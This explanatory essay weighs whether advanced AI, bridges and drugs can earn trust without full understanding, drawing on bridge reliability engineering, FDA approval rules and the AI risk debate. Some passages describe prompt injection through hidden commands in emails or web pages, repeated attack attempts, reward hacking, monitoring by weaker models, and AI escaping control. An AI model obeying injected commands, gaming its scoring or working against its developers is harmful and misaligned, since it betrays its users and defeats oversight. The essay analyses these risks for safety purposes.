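# How advanced AI differs from bridges, drugs and conventional software, and what the differences mean for safety standards

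## What is claimed when people say AI is not like a bridge, a drug or a program?

People debating the safety of artificial intelligence often compare it with older technologies. Bridges, medicines and computer programs can all kill people, but societies allow them because engineers, pharmacologists and programmers know enough to predict, within limits, when they will fail. Some people argue that nobody knows that much about advanced AI, meaning the large language models behind today's chatbots and the more capable general-purpose systems that companies hope to build from them. They conclude that AI must meet a different standard of safety, or that companies must not build it yet.

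One of the milder versions of the argument appears in the Scientific American essay *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*. It argues that people trust what they can predict, and that nobody can find out why a self-driving car swerved by looking through its parameters. The essay therefore calls for researchers to solve this problem before AI spreads so far into power grids and weapons that humans can no longer step in.

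Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the harshest version of the claim. They are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for two decades. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that beats every human at almost every mental task, with current techniques and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI" (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In *The Problem*, MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. The book's prediction is conditional on the present understanding of AI, which raises the question of how much knowledge other dangerous technologies have needed.

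In this debate, pessimists think catastrophe from advanced AI is likely under present methods, while optimists think ordinary or improving means can avoid it.

### How a company makes a model

A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download, has 405 billion of them. Yudkowsky and Soares go through the model piece by piece in *A Full Description of an LLM*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

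The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it stores a list of 16,384 numbers, and these lists alone take up about 2.1 billion weights. The model converts a passage of text into these lists and puts them through 126 layers of arithmetic. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for earlier tokens. The list for "right", for instance, can come to reflect whether the earlier words are about directions or correct answers. Another operation expands each list, transforms it and compresses it again. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A short program written by people picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again.

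Meta's engineers chose that arrangement. They did not choose the weights, which start out random and take their final values in training, through a procedure called gradient descent. The model processes a stretch of real text and assigns some probability p to the token that actually follows. The training program scores the error as L = −log p, which is small when p is high. It then works out, for each weight w, how L would change if w changed a little, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In its simplest form the rule is

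w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Llama's training covered 15.6 trillion tokens and took roughly 38 septillion (3.8 × 10²⁵) arithmetic operations. At no point did a person decide what any weight should mean. Later rounds of training turn a predictor of text into an assistant, and they too work by scoring the model's outputs and adjusting the weights.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrasts AI with ordinary software. If a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, that is because somebody programmed it to. But when a model summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose one word over another. A developer who dislikes something a model does therefore has no line of code to find and delete. The developer can train the model further or change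 its instructions, and then see what happens.

### "Grown, not crafted", and the charge of alchemy

Yudkowsky and Soares sum this up by saying that AIs are "grown, not crafted". They compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) instead compares them to gardeners, who supply a plant with water, soil and sunlight but need to know little about photosynthesis.

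Pessimists are not the only people who describe AI this way. Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that such systems "are grown more than they are built". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, told *60 Minutes* that researchers designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares language models to a tomato plant, which one can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

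The slogan combines two claims. The first is that no person designed the AI's mechanism, and the second is that no person can now explain it. The first does not imply the second, because a mechanism that nobody designed might still become well understood, as much of the human body has.

To support the claim about knowledge, Yudkowsky and Soares compare trained models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Deep Blue's builders could have explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing one would change its play. They estimate that interpretability, the research on reading the insides of trained models, has reached less than a thousandth of that understanding. They say they did not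 calculate this figure, so it is best read as showing how far they think the research still has to go.

They also answer the objection that everything in a model is known arithmetic. They agree that it is, but say that arithmetic is the wrong level of explanation. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be correct but wouldn't help them.

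People who call AI "alchemy" are criticizing the field more than its products. An alchemist could have recipes that worked without a theory to explain why they worked or when they would stop working. The term comes from the book's eleventh chapter, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, which discusses how AI companies are trying to align superintelligence (get it to pursue the aims its makers intend). *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports the broader charge that companies are building software they do not understand.

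One example is SwiGLU, a component of Llama that researchers found by trying many variants of a formula and keeping the best. Its inventors wrote that they had no explanation and jokingly credited "divine benevolence". This is a single paper, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, that people who find such improvements often admit to not knowing why they work. If so, trial and error plays a large part even in the portion of a model that humans design.

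*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023) had already described the alternative. Researchers would write by hand small programs that do parts of what trained models do and that nobody previously knew how to write. They would find a model's strange failures before anyone stumbled on them. Several teams with this record would hold competing theories of how AI minds will work as they grow. These conditions are demanding, but one could check whether they had been met.

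### Four things that trust can rest on

To say that people "understand" a bridge runs several things together. Trust in a technology can rest on at least four supports:

- a specification, which states what the system must and must not do, and under which conditions, precisely enough to check the system against it;
- a design theory, meaning knowledge that predicts, before anyone builds or uses the thing, how it will behave and when it will fail;
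- internals that people can inspect, so that they can trace a behaviour to the part that produces it;
- a record of tests and use.

Engineers judge a bridge's safety mainly by design theory, calculating strengths and loads before construction starts. Evidence for a drug's safety comes mainly from its record, above all in clinical trials. With software, people rely mainly on inspecting the internals, since programmers wrote the code and can read it. Where failure would be serious, they also have a specification to check the code against.

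Pessimists think advanced AI does badly on all four, though in different ways. On specification, MIRI holds that human values are too complex for anyone to write down correctly as a goal for a superintelligence. It adds that developers have no method for giving a model a chosen inner property or verifying that the model has it, a complaint as much about inspection as about specification. On design theory, pessimists liken AI development to alchemy.

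AI does have a track record, since companies test their models and large numbers of people use them. Pessimists deny that this record is good evidence of how a system powerful enough to escape control would behave. Soares imagines testing Bob, a candidate for dictator, by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the test shows little about what he would do with an army. The pessimists' position is therefore best described as a claim that AI almost entirely lacks the other three supports, together with a doubt about how much its track record applies to such a powerful system.

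### The premise and the inference

The argument's factual premise is that older technologies have these supports and AI lacks them. The inference is that AI should meet a different standard or be delayed. A critic may accept either the premise or the inference and reject the other.

Amodei accepts the premise about as fully as anyone. He calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", and says it would be basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI works. But he does not conclude that companies should stop building it. He asks for more interpretability research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to allow more time. He thinks it is too early for governments to require inspections of models' internals, because nobody yet knows what such a law should require.

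Soares draws a far stricter rule from much the same facts. He says a developer should get a licence to make a system more capable only with "a full detailed understanding of the system" and a solid case that the step will not be catastrophic. In the same essay, he says that codebases which seem to run smoothly turn out, when read, to depend on decades-old hacks and coincidences. Ordinary software would therefore fail his test, so he is asking more of AI than society asks of programs. The comparison with programs cannot by itself justify that stricter standard.

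The justification for a stricter standard has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the consequences of failure. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Faults in a probe often show up only after launch, a reactor can run away faster than its operators can react, and computer security has to hold against an intelligent opponent, who in this case might be the AI. After a bridge collapses, engineers study the wreck and revise the rules, but nobody could do that if the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone. Someone persuaded by this argument might want a stricter standard for AI even after deciding that bridges and drugs were never that well understood. Without it, one can accept that models are opaque and still see no case for a halt.

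### Four kinds of reply

Some optimists argue that the older technologies lacked these supports too. Guzey, in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, written two years before the book, recalls that flight came from two bicycle makers without formal training rather than from learned treatises. A commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* adds that the Wright brothers followed the published aerodynamic data, found much of it wrong, and built a wind tunnel in which they tested over two hundred wings and wing sections. By the end of 1902 they had made more than a thousand glides.

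The history of flight shows that theory does not always come first, but it is less clear that it supports the optimists. The Wrights had their own accurate data and a controllable glider before they added an engine, and the pilot bore most of the risk. The history also shows how a technology began, while the pessimists compare AI with technologies that society has since learned to trust.

A second reply is that AI has more of these supports than pessimists claim. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the boldest version of this claim, telling the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later conceded that it was. The signatories included Yann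 LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research. He has separately proposed building AI around objectives that engineers write by hand, a plan the researcher Steven Byrnes considers incomplete.

The commenter on Soares's essay makes a more careful case, noting that when researchers disable part of a neural network, later parts often correct the error without retraining. This suggests that these systems are sturdier than an aircraft with a few parts missing. Certain strings did make GPT models behave bizarrely, but the commenter attributes this to an ordinary software mistake, in which tokens left over from an earlier dataset were never trained. This is evidence of robustness to damage and noise, but it doesn't establish whether a model would keep to its makers' aims in a new situation.

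Amodei is the most prominent person who thinks the gap is closing. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027, but he worried that AI might advance too fast for this to arrive in time. That worry looks reasonable, since Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models for alignment "is starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability research too, but guess that it is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. They also doubt that seeing a problem inside a model would be enough to fix it.

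The remaining reply, which Kraus makes, accepts that the gap exists but denies that safety requires closing it. He agrees that models are opaque, but points out that developers, unlike evolution, can pause training, devise test cases and change course. They can also use cheap models to monitor the outputs of expensive ones, and use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic has made a case for going ahead without deep understanding, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position by treating AI as a normal technology. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) challenge the inference on different grounds. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and analogies instead of evidence.

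Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI people can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill them, so methods proven on the weaker system may fail on the stronger. Kraus objects that they never explain why the two should be so sharply divided. If capabilities and dangers grow gradually, each step gives some warning about the next, and a record of tests can provide much of the assurance that theory provides for a bridge, but it can't do so if they jump suddenly.

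## Why do engineers trust a bridge, and could AI have a safety factor?

Before a new road bridge opens, its designers calculate how likely its parts are to fail, and other engineers check the calculation. AI companies have nothing like this for their models. Whether they could develop something similar depends on what goes into the calculation and on how much of the trust in bridges comes from it.

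Designers first estimate the loads from the bridge's own weight, the heaviest traffic it is likely to carry in its lifetime, and the wind. Laboratories test samples of steel and concrete, so designers know how strong the materials are and how much that strength varies. The designers then use mechanics to calculate the stress in each beam or cable, and make every part stronger than the calculation requires. After the bridge opens, inspectors check it for rust and cracks.

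Parts of this routine are old. According to *Engineering Success and Disaster*, Aldrich's (1999) history of American railway bridges, competent engineers were calculating the load on each member (a single beam, post or rod) from the 1840s on. Experiments had put the breaking strength of wrought iron at around 50,000 pounds per square inch. By the Civil War, a skilled engineer could give every member a safety factor of four or five, meaning it would break only at four or five times the expected load. The factor allowed for whatever the engineer was unsure of, such as the quality of the iron.

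### What a safety factor leaves out

A safety factor compares two averages and ignores how much the load and the strength vary around them. Modern bridge codes therefore rely on a second quantity, the reliability index:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(sd of strength² + sd of load²)

Here sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The numerator is the average gap between strength and load. The denominator is the standard deviation of that gap, because the squared standard deviations of two independent quantities add. A member fails when the gap drops below zero, so β is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If strength and load both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

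Suppose the load on a beam averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 15, and its strength averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20. The gap averages 100, and its standard deviation is √(20² + 15²) = 25. Dividing the average gap by its standard deviation gives β = 4.0, and the chance of failure is about 3 in 100,000. Now suppose the load varies more, with a standard deviation of 40. The safety factor is still 2, but β falls to about 2.2 and the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 80, which is about 400 times higher.

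A designer can restore the lost safety by using more material. If the mean strength rises to 300 and its standard deviation rises proportionally, to 30, the gap averages 200 with a standard deviation of 50, and β is 4.0 again. The safety factor is now 3. But a designer must know how widely the load varies to tell that 3 is enough and 2 is not.

The chance of failure also depends on the shape of the distribution. The figure of 3 in 100,000 comes from the far tail of the bell curve, where engineers have few observations. If they knew the means and standard deviations but nothing about the shape, they could conclude only that the chance of failure is at most 1/(1 + β²) (Cantelli's inequality), which is 1 in 17 for a β of 4.

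### The number in the bridge code

The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) publishes the main bridge code in the United States. AASHTO (2010), an earlier edition, gives a target β of 3.5, or a chance of failure of about 2 in 10,000 over a 75-year design life (2.7 in a million per year). The Eurocode, the European counterpart, recommends a minimum β of 3.3, 3.8 or 4.3 over 50 years, depending on how much harm a collapse would do.

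These targets are not measured rates of collapse. Aspire (2008), a magazine for bridge engineers, explains that the American figure applies to a single member, such as a girder. When one girder starts to fail, the deck can pass its load to the girders beside it, so the whole bridge is safer than a single girder. Engineers have plenty of data on how members fail, but little on how whole bridges fail.

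The target also came from past practice rather than physics. *Reliability Calibration of Bridge Design Code*, a 1986 paper, describes one such calibration. The existing code had produced safe bridges even though trucks had grown much heavier, so the researchers calculated β for typical spans that met the code and based their target on the results. The later code's writers used a 1975 Ontario survey of about 9,000 trucks, mostly ones that looked heavily loaded, to extrapolate the heaviest load in 75 years. Nowak and Iatsko (2017) noted in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* that the code's factors were still based on statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s. The original work also covered only the strength of girder bridges. Aspire's *Calibration of Rating Factors for Segmental Bridges* describes a separate project to calibrate cracking limits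 for segmental bridges, another common type.

So even for bridges, the design theory relies on a record of use, because engineers set the acceptable level of risk largely by looking at bridges that had stood up. Inspection also reduces the uncertainty in the formula's denominator, which can make a higher reliability target more worthwhile, according to *Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety.

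### Did one in four iron bridges fall?

The claim that one in four nineteenth-century iron railway bridges failed cannot be traced to a proper source, although people who doubt that bridges were always well understood often repeat it.

The nearest thing to an origin is a footnote in David McCullough's *The Great Bridge*, a history of the Brooklyn Bridge. McCullough wrote that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built". The footnote, as quoted in the blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870's* (2020), gives no source and covers road bridges as well as railway bridges. The figure of forty may come from *Bridge Disasters in America* (Vose, 1887), an engineering professor's polemic for better inspection that gives "not less than forty" falls a year, but nothing confirms the link.

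The fraction is much harder to believe than the forty. If forty bridges were a quarter of those built, Americans were building only 160 a year. Yet a survey by the engineer Theodore Cooper, which Aldrich reproduces, implies that the country had 24,450 iron railway bridges longer than 20 feet in 1889. American builders had taken up iron trusses only in the 1850s and 1860s, so they must have averaged more than 600 a year in that class alone. (Cooper had hard data for railways with 37 percent of the track and extrapolated to the rest.)

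Aldrich himself estimates that in 1888 and 1889 about one iron railway bridge in 4,445 failed each year, and one wooden bridge in 726. Both rates are too low, because the man who collected the accidents left out trestles and washouts that involved no train. At the iron rate, about one bridge in 60 would fail over 75 years. That is far fewer than one in four, but the annual rate is still about 80 times the annual risk in the modern American target. The comparison is rough, since the iron rate is based on real accidents and the target is a calculated chance of failure for a single structural member.

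### Failures that engineers understood, and failures that they didn't

The worst of these accidents happened at Ashtabula, Ohio, in December 1876, when an eleven-year-old iron bridge collapsed under a passenger train and 89 people died. Investigators found that one of its main members had a safety factor of only 1.6, when good practice required at least five. Cooper concluded that the failure had "taught us nothing that we did not know before". The railway's president, an old-school builder who worked by rule of thumb, had designed the bridge.

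Collapses like this are weak evidence that bridges never rested on understood physics, because the physics was available and some builders didn't use it. Bridges built by those who did could still fail. To save money, many American railways bought structures only slightly stronger than the trains of the day required, and then ran heavier trains. On the Baltimore & Ohio, an early locomotive weighed about 10.5 tons in 1835, and the company was running engines of 52.6 tons by 1873 and 80.4 tons by the 1890s.

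Aldrich finds that the most common single cause of bridge failure was a derailed train knocking out part of the structure. Fewer than half of the bridges that failed simply collapsed under a train's weight. American builders liked to join members with pins because a crew could put up a pinned bridge in hours, but the loss of one post could bring down the rest. One pinned bridge fell in 1887 after a locomotive threw a cow into it. Bridges with riveted joints often stayed up after losing several members.

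Engineers disagreed over whether collapses caused by derailed trains counted as bridge failures. Cooper asked whether anybody wanted bridges that could withstand the impact of a train, and blamed the managers who let trains derail. Charles Stowell, who inspected bridges for New York State, answered that as long as trains ran into bridges, a safe bridge had to survive the impact. Both men could calculate the strength of a truss, but they disagreed about what a bridge should be required to withstand. AI developers face a similar question about whether a model should stay safe when a user does something foolish with it.

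Railways used to test a new bridge by parking as many locomotives on it as would fit. Engineers gave this up as unsound because a bridge that passed might still fall with one more pound on it, and because the test could strain the iron past the point where it springs back, leaving the bridge weaker than before. They came to trust calculation combined with tests on materials and full-sized structural members.

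Railway bridge accidents fell in the 1890s even as traffic grew. Aldrich credits several causes. Better theory helped, but railways also replaced wood with metal, laid stronger floors, and inspected bridges more often, while cheaper steel and new rivet guns made sturdier designs affordable.

Some failures did reveal something designers hadn't known or considered. In 1847 a cast-iron bridge over the River Dee at Chester broke under a train. The Open University's *Early disasters* blames designers' failure to consider how brittle cast iron is. The bridge's engineer, Robert Stephenson, used wrought iron for his next bridges and tested his materials more rigorously. After the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in 1879, engineers built truss bridges to resist much stronger winds, according to American Scientist. But the head of the inquiry had also found the Tay Bridge badly built and maintained.

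The clearest case is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, a long suspension bridge with an unusually shallow and narrow deck. According to Invention & Technology, it fell on 7 November 1940 in a fairly moderate wind of 42 miles an hour. It had been open for four months. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, which the bridge was strong enough to bear. They had not modelled how a light deck that begins to twist changes the flow of air, which can then make the deck twist further. The deck had moved so much from the start that drivers came to enjoy the ride. When it fell, engineers at the University of Washington were testing a scale model in a wind tunnel and had suggested remedies.

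The reliability formula would not have helped at Tacoma, because it treats load and strength as independent, and there the load depended on how the bridge moved. β covers only the failure modes included in the calculation, so a bridge with an excellent index for every known failure mode can still fall from an unknown one.

The historian of engineering Henry Petroski thought that such surprises happened about every thirty years. *engineering dreams into disaster (2026)* lists his examples as the Dee, the Tay, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma, and two box-girder bridges in 1970. Robert Scanlan of Johns Hopkins University dismissed the idea and said that engineers avoid major catastrophes by looking at things over and over. Five dates chosen from hundreds of collapses are weak evidence for a cycle, especially as they leave out Ashtabula. But repeated checking would not have saved Tacoma unless somebody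 had checked for the problem that destroyed it.

The pessimists' picture is fair for an ordinary modern girder bridge. It is less accurate for the first bridges of a new kind, which are the better comparison for a technology as young as AI. Useful structures have often been built before there was a full theory of them, but even then engineers could learn from each failure.

### What would count as load and strength for a model?

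MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) points out that engineers who estimate the chance of an industrial catastrophe usually have years or decades of historical data and detailed causal models. Suppose one of them tried to calculate β for a language model anyway. The load might be how difficult or unusual a request is. The strength would be the most demanding request the model can handle while still meeting its specification, and the margin would be the difference between the two.

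Engineers measure a beam's load and its strength in the same units, so they can subtract one from the other. The first obstacle to doing this for AI is that no accepted scale measures both the demands of a request and a model's ability to handle them.

A deeper problem is that a model's success on a hard task doesn't assure us that it can do easier ones. If a bridge can carry forty tonnes in the middle of a span, it can carry thirty there. Even the discredited test with parked locomotives showed that a lighter train could have crossed that day. Models often lack this consistency. One may solve a hard problem and fail an easier one, or change its answer because somebody reworded the question in a way no human reader would think important.

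The spread of the load is easier to estimate, at least for narrow jobs. A company that uses a model to sort invoices can sample real invoices and count the errors. As long as the invoices stay much the same, this gives a failure rate, and the company can decide what rate it will tolerate. It can do this without β or a theory of how the model works. The estimate becomes unreliable when the work changes, and companies keep giving models new tools and longer tasks. Railways had the same problem when trains got heavier, but they could measure the new load by weighing the locomotives.

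AI developers could also borrow redundancy from bridges by having a second model check the first, much as one girder takes load from another. If each model misses one error in a hundred, and they miss them independently, both will miss only one in 10,000. But two models trained on similar text by similar methods may well miss the same errors, and if they always do, the second model adds nothing. The gain depends on how far their errors overlap, which somebody has to measure.

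### The proposal to overbuild

*Why AI coders need to start thinking like mechanical engineers*, a leading article in The Economist in September 2025, recommended that AI engineers copy Victorian engineers. It was concerned that language models cannot reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they are only meant to read, so an attacker can hide a command in an email or a web page and the model may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is most dangerous when one system reads untrusted material, has access to secrets and can send messages to the outside world, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta".

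The Economist argued that programmers treat a security hole as a mistake that goes away once they fix it. With AI models, more training and better instructions lower the risk but cannot remove it, because the output is partly random. Victorian engineers could not be sure of their iron, so they built in more strength than they expected to need. AI engineers could do the same by using a more powerful model than the task requires, since the best models are harder to trick. They could limit how many outside queries a model accepts, based on the damage a malicious query might do. They could also make systems fail safely by giving a model access only to the secrets it needs.

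This history is selective, because the Victorian bridges that people admire today are the ones that survived. The Dee and Tay bridges were also Victorian, and they collapsed. Still, people at the time believed that Britain's heavier bridges were much safer than America's light ones, although the British Board of Trade kept no figures that could confirm it.

The three suggestions also differ in how much they resemble a safety factor. Choosing a stronger model is like adding iron to a bridge, but nobody can say how much safety it adds. The cap on queries is closer to a weight limit, and it works because people can count queries. Keeping secrets away from the model differs from both because it limits the damage if the model fails, however likely that is. The last two measures apply to the system around the model, which people did design and can inspect.

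The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about the security of language models, agreed that software built on them needs tolerances and redundancy. But in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, he rejected this approach for security, where "99% is a failing grade". If 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will find one that does.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that chance is 63% after a hundred attempts and over 99% after five hundred, which a program can easily make. Real attackers should do better, because they learn from their failures and can share what works.

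Calculating a reliability index requires a stable distribution of loads, which an AI system under attack lacks because the attacker chooses the load. Civil engineers mostly leave sabotage to the police, so they can treat a survey of past trucks as a reasonable guide to future ones, since drivers don't look for the weakest girder. A survey of past prompts tells a defender little about future attacks, because attackers will write whatever the defences fail to stop. The system's average strength therefore matters much less than its strength at the weakest point.

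Willison recommends removing one part of the trifecta altogether, and he thinks the easiest to remove is usually the model's ability to send data out. If an assistant cannot send anything to a stranger, a hidden command to do so will fail, however cleverly it is worded. Engineers would recognise this principle too. When a design has a known way of failing, they can change the design so that the failure cannot happen. But removing this ability makes the assistant less useful, and somebody has to be sure that the assistant has no other way to send data out.

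Security engineers sometimes have margins, which they measure by the effort an attack would take. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attacker with given tools, and cryptographers choose keys so long that the best known attack would take an impractical amount of computing. AI developers could try to measure how long experts need to break a model's defences, and a longer time would be an improvement. But the result would be an upper limit on the effort needed, since the next attacker might find a faster way.

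### Which AI risks have an adversary?

Many AI failures involve no attacker, including factual mistakes, misread requests and clumsy use of tools. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) gives the example of a person asking an AI agent, a model that can take actions, for coffee. The agent might buy a coffee plantation, or order a cup for delivery in three weeks. The engineering analogy works fairly well for these failures because developers can estimate how often they happen in a given setting, cap what an agent may spend, and make it ask before any large purchase.

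They can also make errors easy to reverse. In *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), Fox argued that engineers should accept that faults will happen and concentrate on recovering quickly. A system's availability is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the time between failures. Fox observed that eBay, which had recently been down for 280 minutes, would have had about the same downtime over a year from one six-minute outage a week, and few people would have noticed. His group was building an undo function for a mail server. A similar function would deal with most unwanted coffee, but not with a secret that has already leaked, and certainly not with the kind of failure that pessimists fear most.

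Prompt injection involves an adversary, as do talking a model into helping with a crime, planting harmful examples in training data, and stealing a model's weights. A low failure rate among ordinary users is weak evidence that an AI system can withstand any of these attacks.

The risk that a model itself works against its developers is harder to classify. If a superintelligence would be an intelligent opponent, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it would be in the attacker's position, and a margin calculated from its past behaviour would fail for the reason Willison gives. If models instead go wrong as machines do, through errors unconnected with anyone's plans, then error rates, spending caps and overbuilding could help a great deal. Some cases fall in between. Training rewards whatever earns a high score, so it can find flaws in the scoring even if nothing in the model intends harm. Those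 flaws are not random errors either, because training has searched them out.

Optimists who want to treat AI like a bridge are therefore assuming something about what models will try to do. It seems reasonable to measure and check that assumption for today's narrow uses, but whether it holds for a system much more capable than its overseers is the point in dispute.

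## How much of our trust in a drug rests on knowing how it works?

Medicine is the best example for people who think society can trust AI without understanding it. Doctors prescribe some drugs without anyone knowing their mechanism of action, the biological process through which a drug works, and regulators allow this. Trust in a drug comes mostly from trials on people. But a trial covers at most a few thousand patients, and a successful drug may go to millions, so there must be some other reason to expect the trial's results to hold for them.

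### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Drug discovery often starts with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease, and chemists look for a molecule that acts on it. In phenotypic screening, researchers instead try many molecules on cells or animals and keep those with a useful effect, whatever the cause. This somewhat resembles the trial and error that produced SwiGLU. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* notes that researchers who work this way may not learn the mechanism until the drug is in human trials, and may still not know it when the drug goes on sale.

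Animal tests show which organs a drug damages and at what dose. Companies also use them to set a starting dose for people, following a method the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out in 2005. Toxicologists find the highest dose that does an animal no observed harm, scale it to humans by body surface area, and usually divide by ten. If that dose in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, multiplying by about 0.16 gives a human equivalent of roughly 8 milligrams per kilogram, so the first volunteers should get no more than about 0.8. Like the safety factors iron-bridge builders used, the division by ten allows for ignorance, since people may be more sensitive to the drug than rats.

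Even a much larger safety factor can fail. In London in 2006, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six became critically ill within a day but survived. The antibody's makers knew exactly which molecule it bound to, but not that human immune cells would respond far more strongly than those of monkeys.

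In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, in rising doses. They learn what dose people tolerate and how fast the body clears the drug, but almost nothing about whether it helps anyone. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients with the disease, and gives a first sign of benefit and a better idea of the right dose. Phase 3 usually enrols several hundred to a few thousand patients, and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

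Phase 3 trials randomly assign patients to get the drug or not, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by luck. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who got the drug. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, explains that controlled trials separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. The trials can do this even if nobody knows why the drug works.

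About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Chemists and biologists thought these drugs were promising, often because they had an idea of how the drugs would work. Pharmacology therefore has much less design theory than bridge engineering. A company cannot calculate whether a new drug will work, so it tests the drug on people in stages that limit the harm if the company is wrong.

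After a drug is approved, doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and the FDA can require further studies. The reports can reveal reactions too rare for any trial to catch. But they are a poor measure of how common a reaction is, because many cases go unreported and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug.

### What American law requires

Congress gave the FDA power to keep unsafe new drugs off the market in 1938, and in 1962 it also required companies to show that their drugs work. The Supreme Court explained that under the 1962 law, the FDA must refuse to approve a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, and must withdraw any approval it has already given such a drug.

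The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its maker claims when used as the label directs. Officials long took the plural "investigations" to mean two trials. In 1997, Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" (Mondaq, *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance*, 2026). The FDA judges safety separately. Since every drug has adverse effects, it asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks in the labelled use.

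None of this requires a known mechanism. The grounds for refusing a drug in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) include inadequate safety tests, results that show the drug is unsafe, too little information to tell whether it is safe, and a lack of substantial evidence that it works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* confirms that a company can get approval without knowing the mechanism, but adds that understanding it well may let the company shorten or skip phase 2. If nobody knows how a drug works, the labelling rules require the company to say so on the label.

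### Drugs that nobody can fully explain

In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) sorted the new drugs of 2013 to 2023 by mechanism. They classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 drugs that the FDA approved (about 8%) and 12 of the 424 that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved (about 3%). Most of the difference comes from 32 drugs of unclear mechanism that only the FDA approved.

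These figures probably understate how much is unknown. The largest group, with 139 of the FDA's approvals, is "enzyme inhibitors", a category based on what a drug acts on. Researchers may know that a molecule blocks an enzyme without knowing why this relieves the disease or what else the molecule does. The count also leaves out older drugs. Even so, new drugs are rarely a complete mystery, and claims that medicine relies on unexplained substances are exaggerated.

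*Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* cites metformin, a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes, as a drug whose workings remain unclear decades after it entered clinical trials. Tricyclic antidepressants are only partly understood. They slow the reabsorption of certain chemical messengers in the brain within hours, but depression usually takes weeks to lift, so the known action cannot be the whole explanation.

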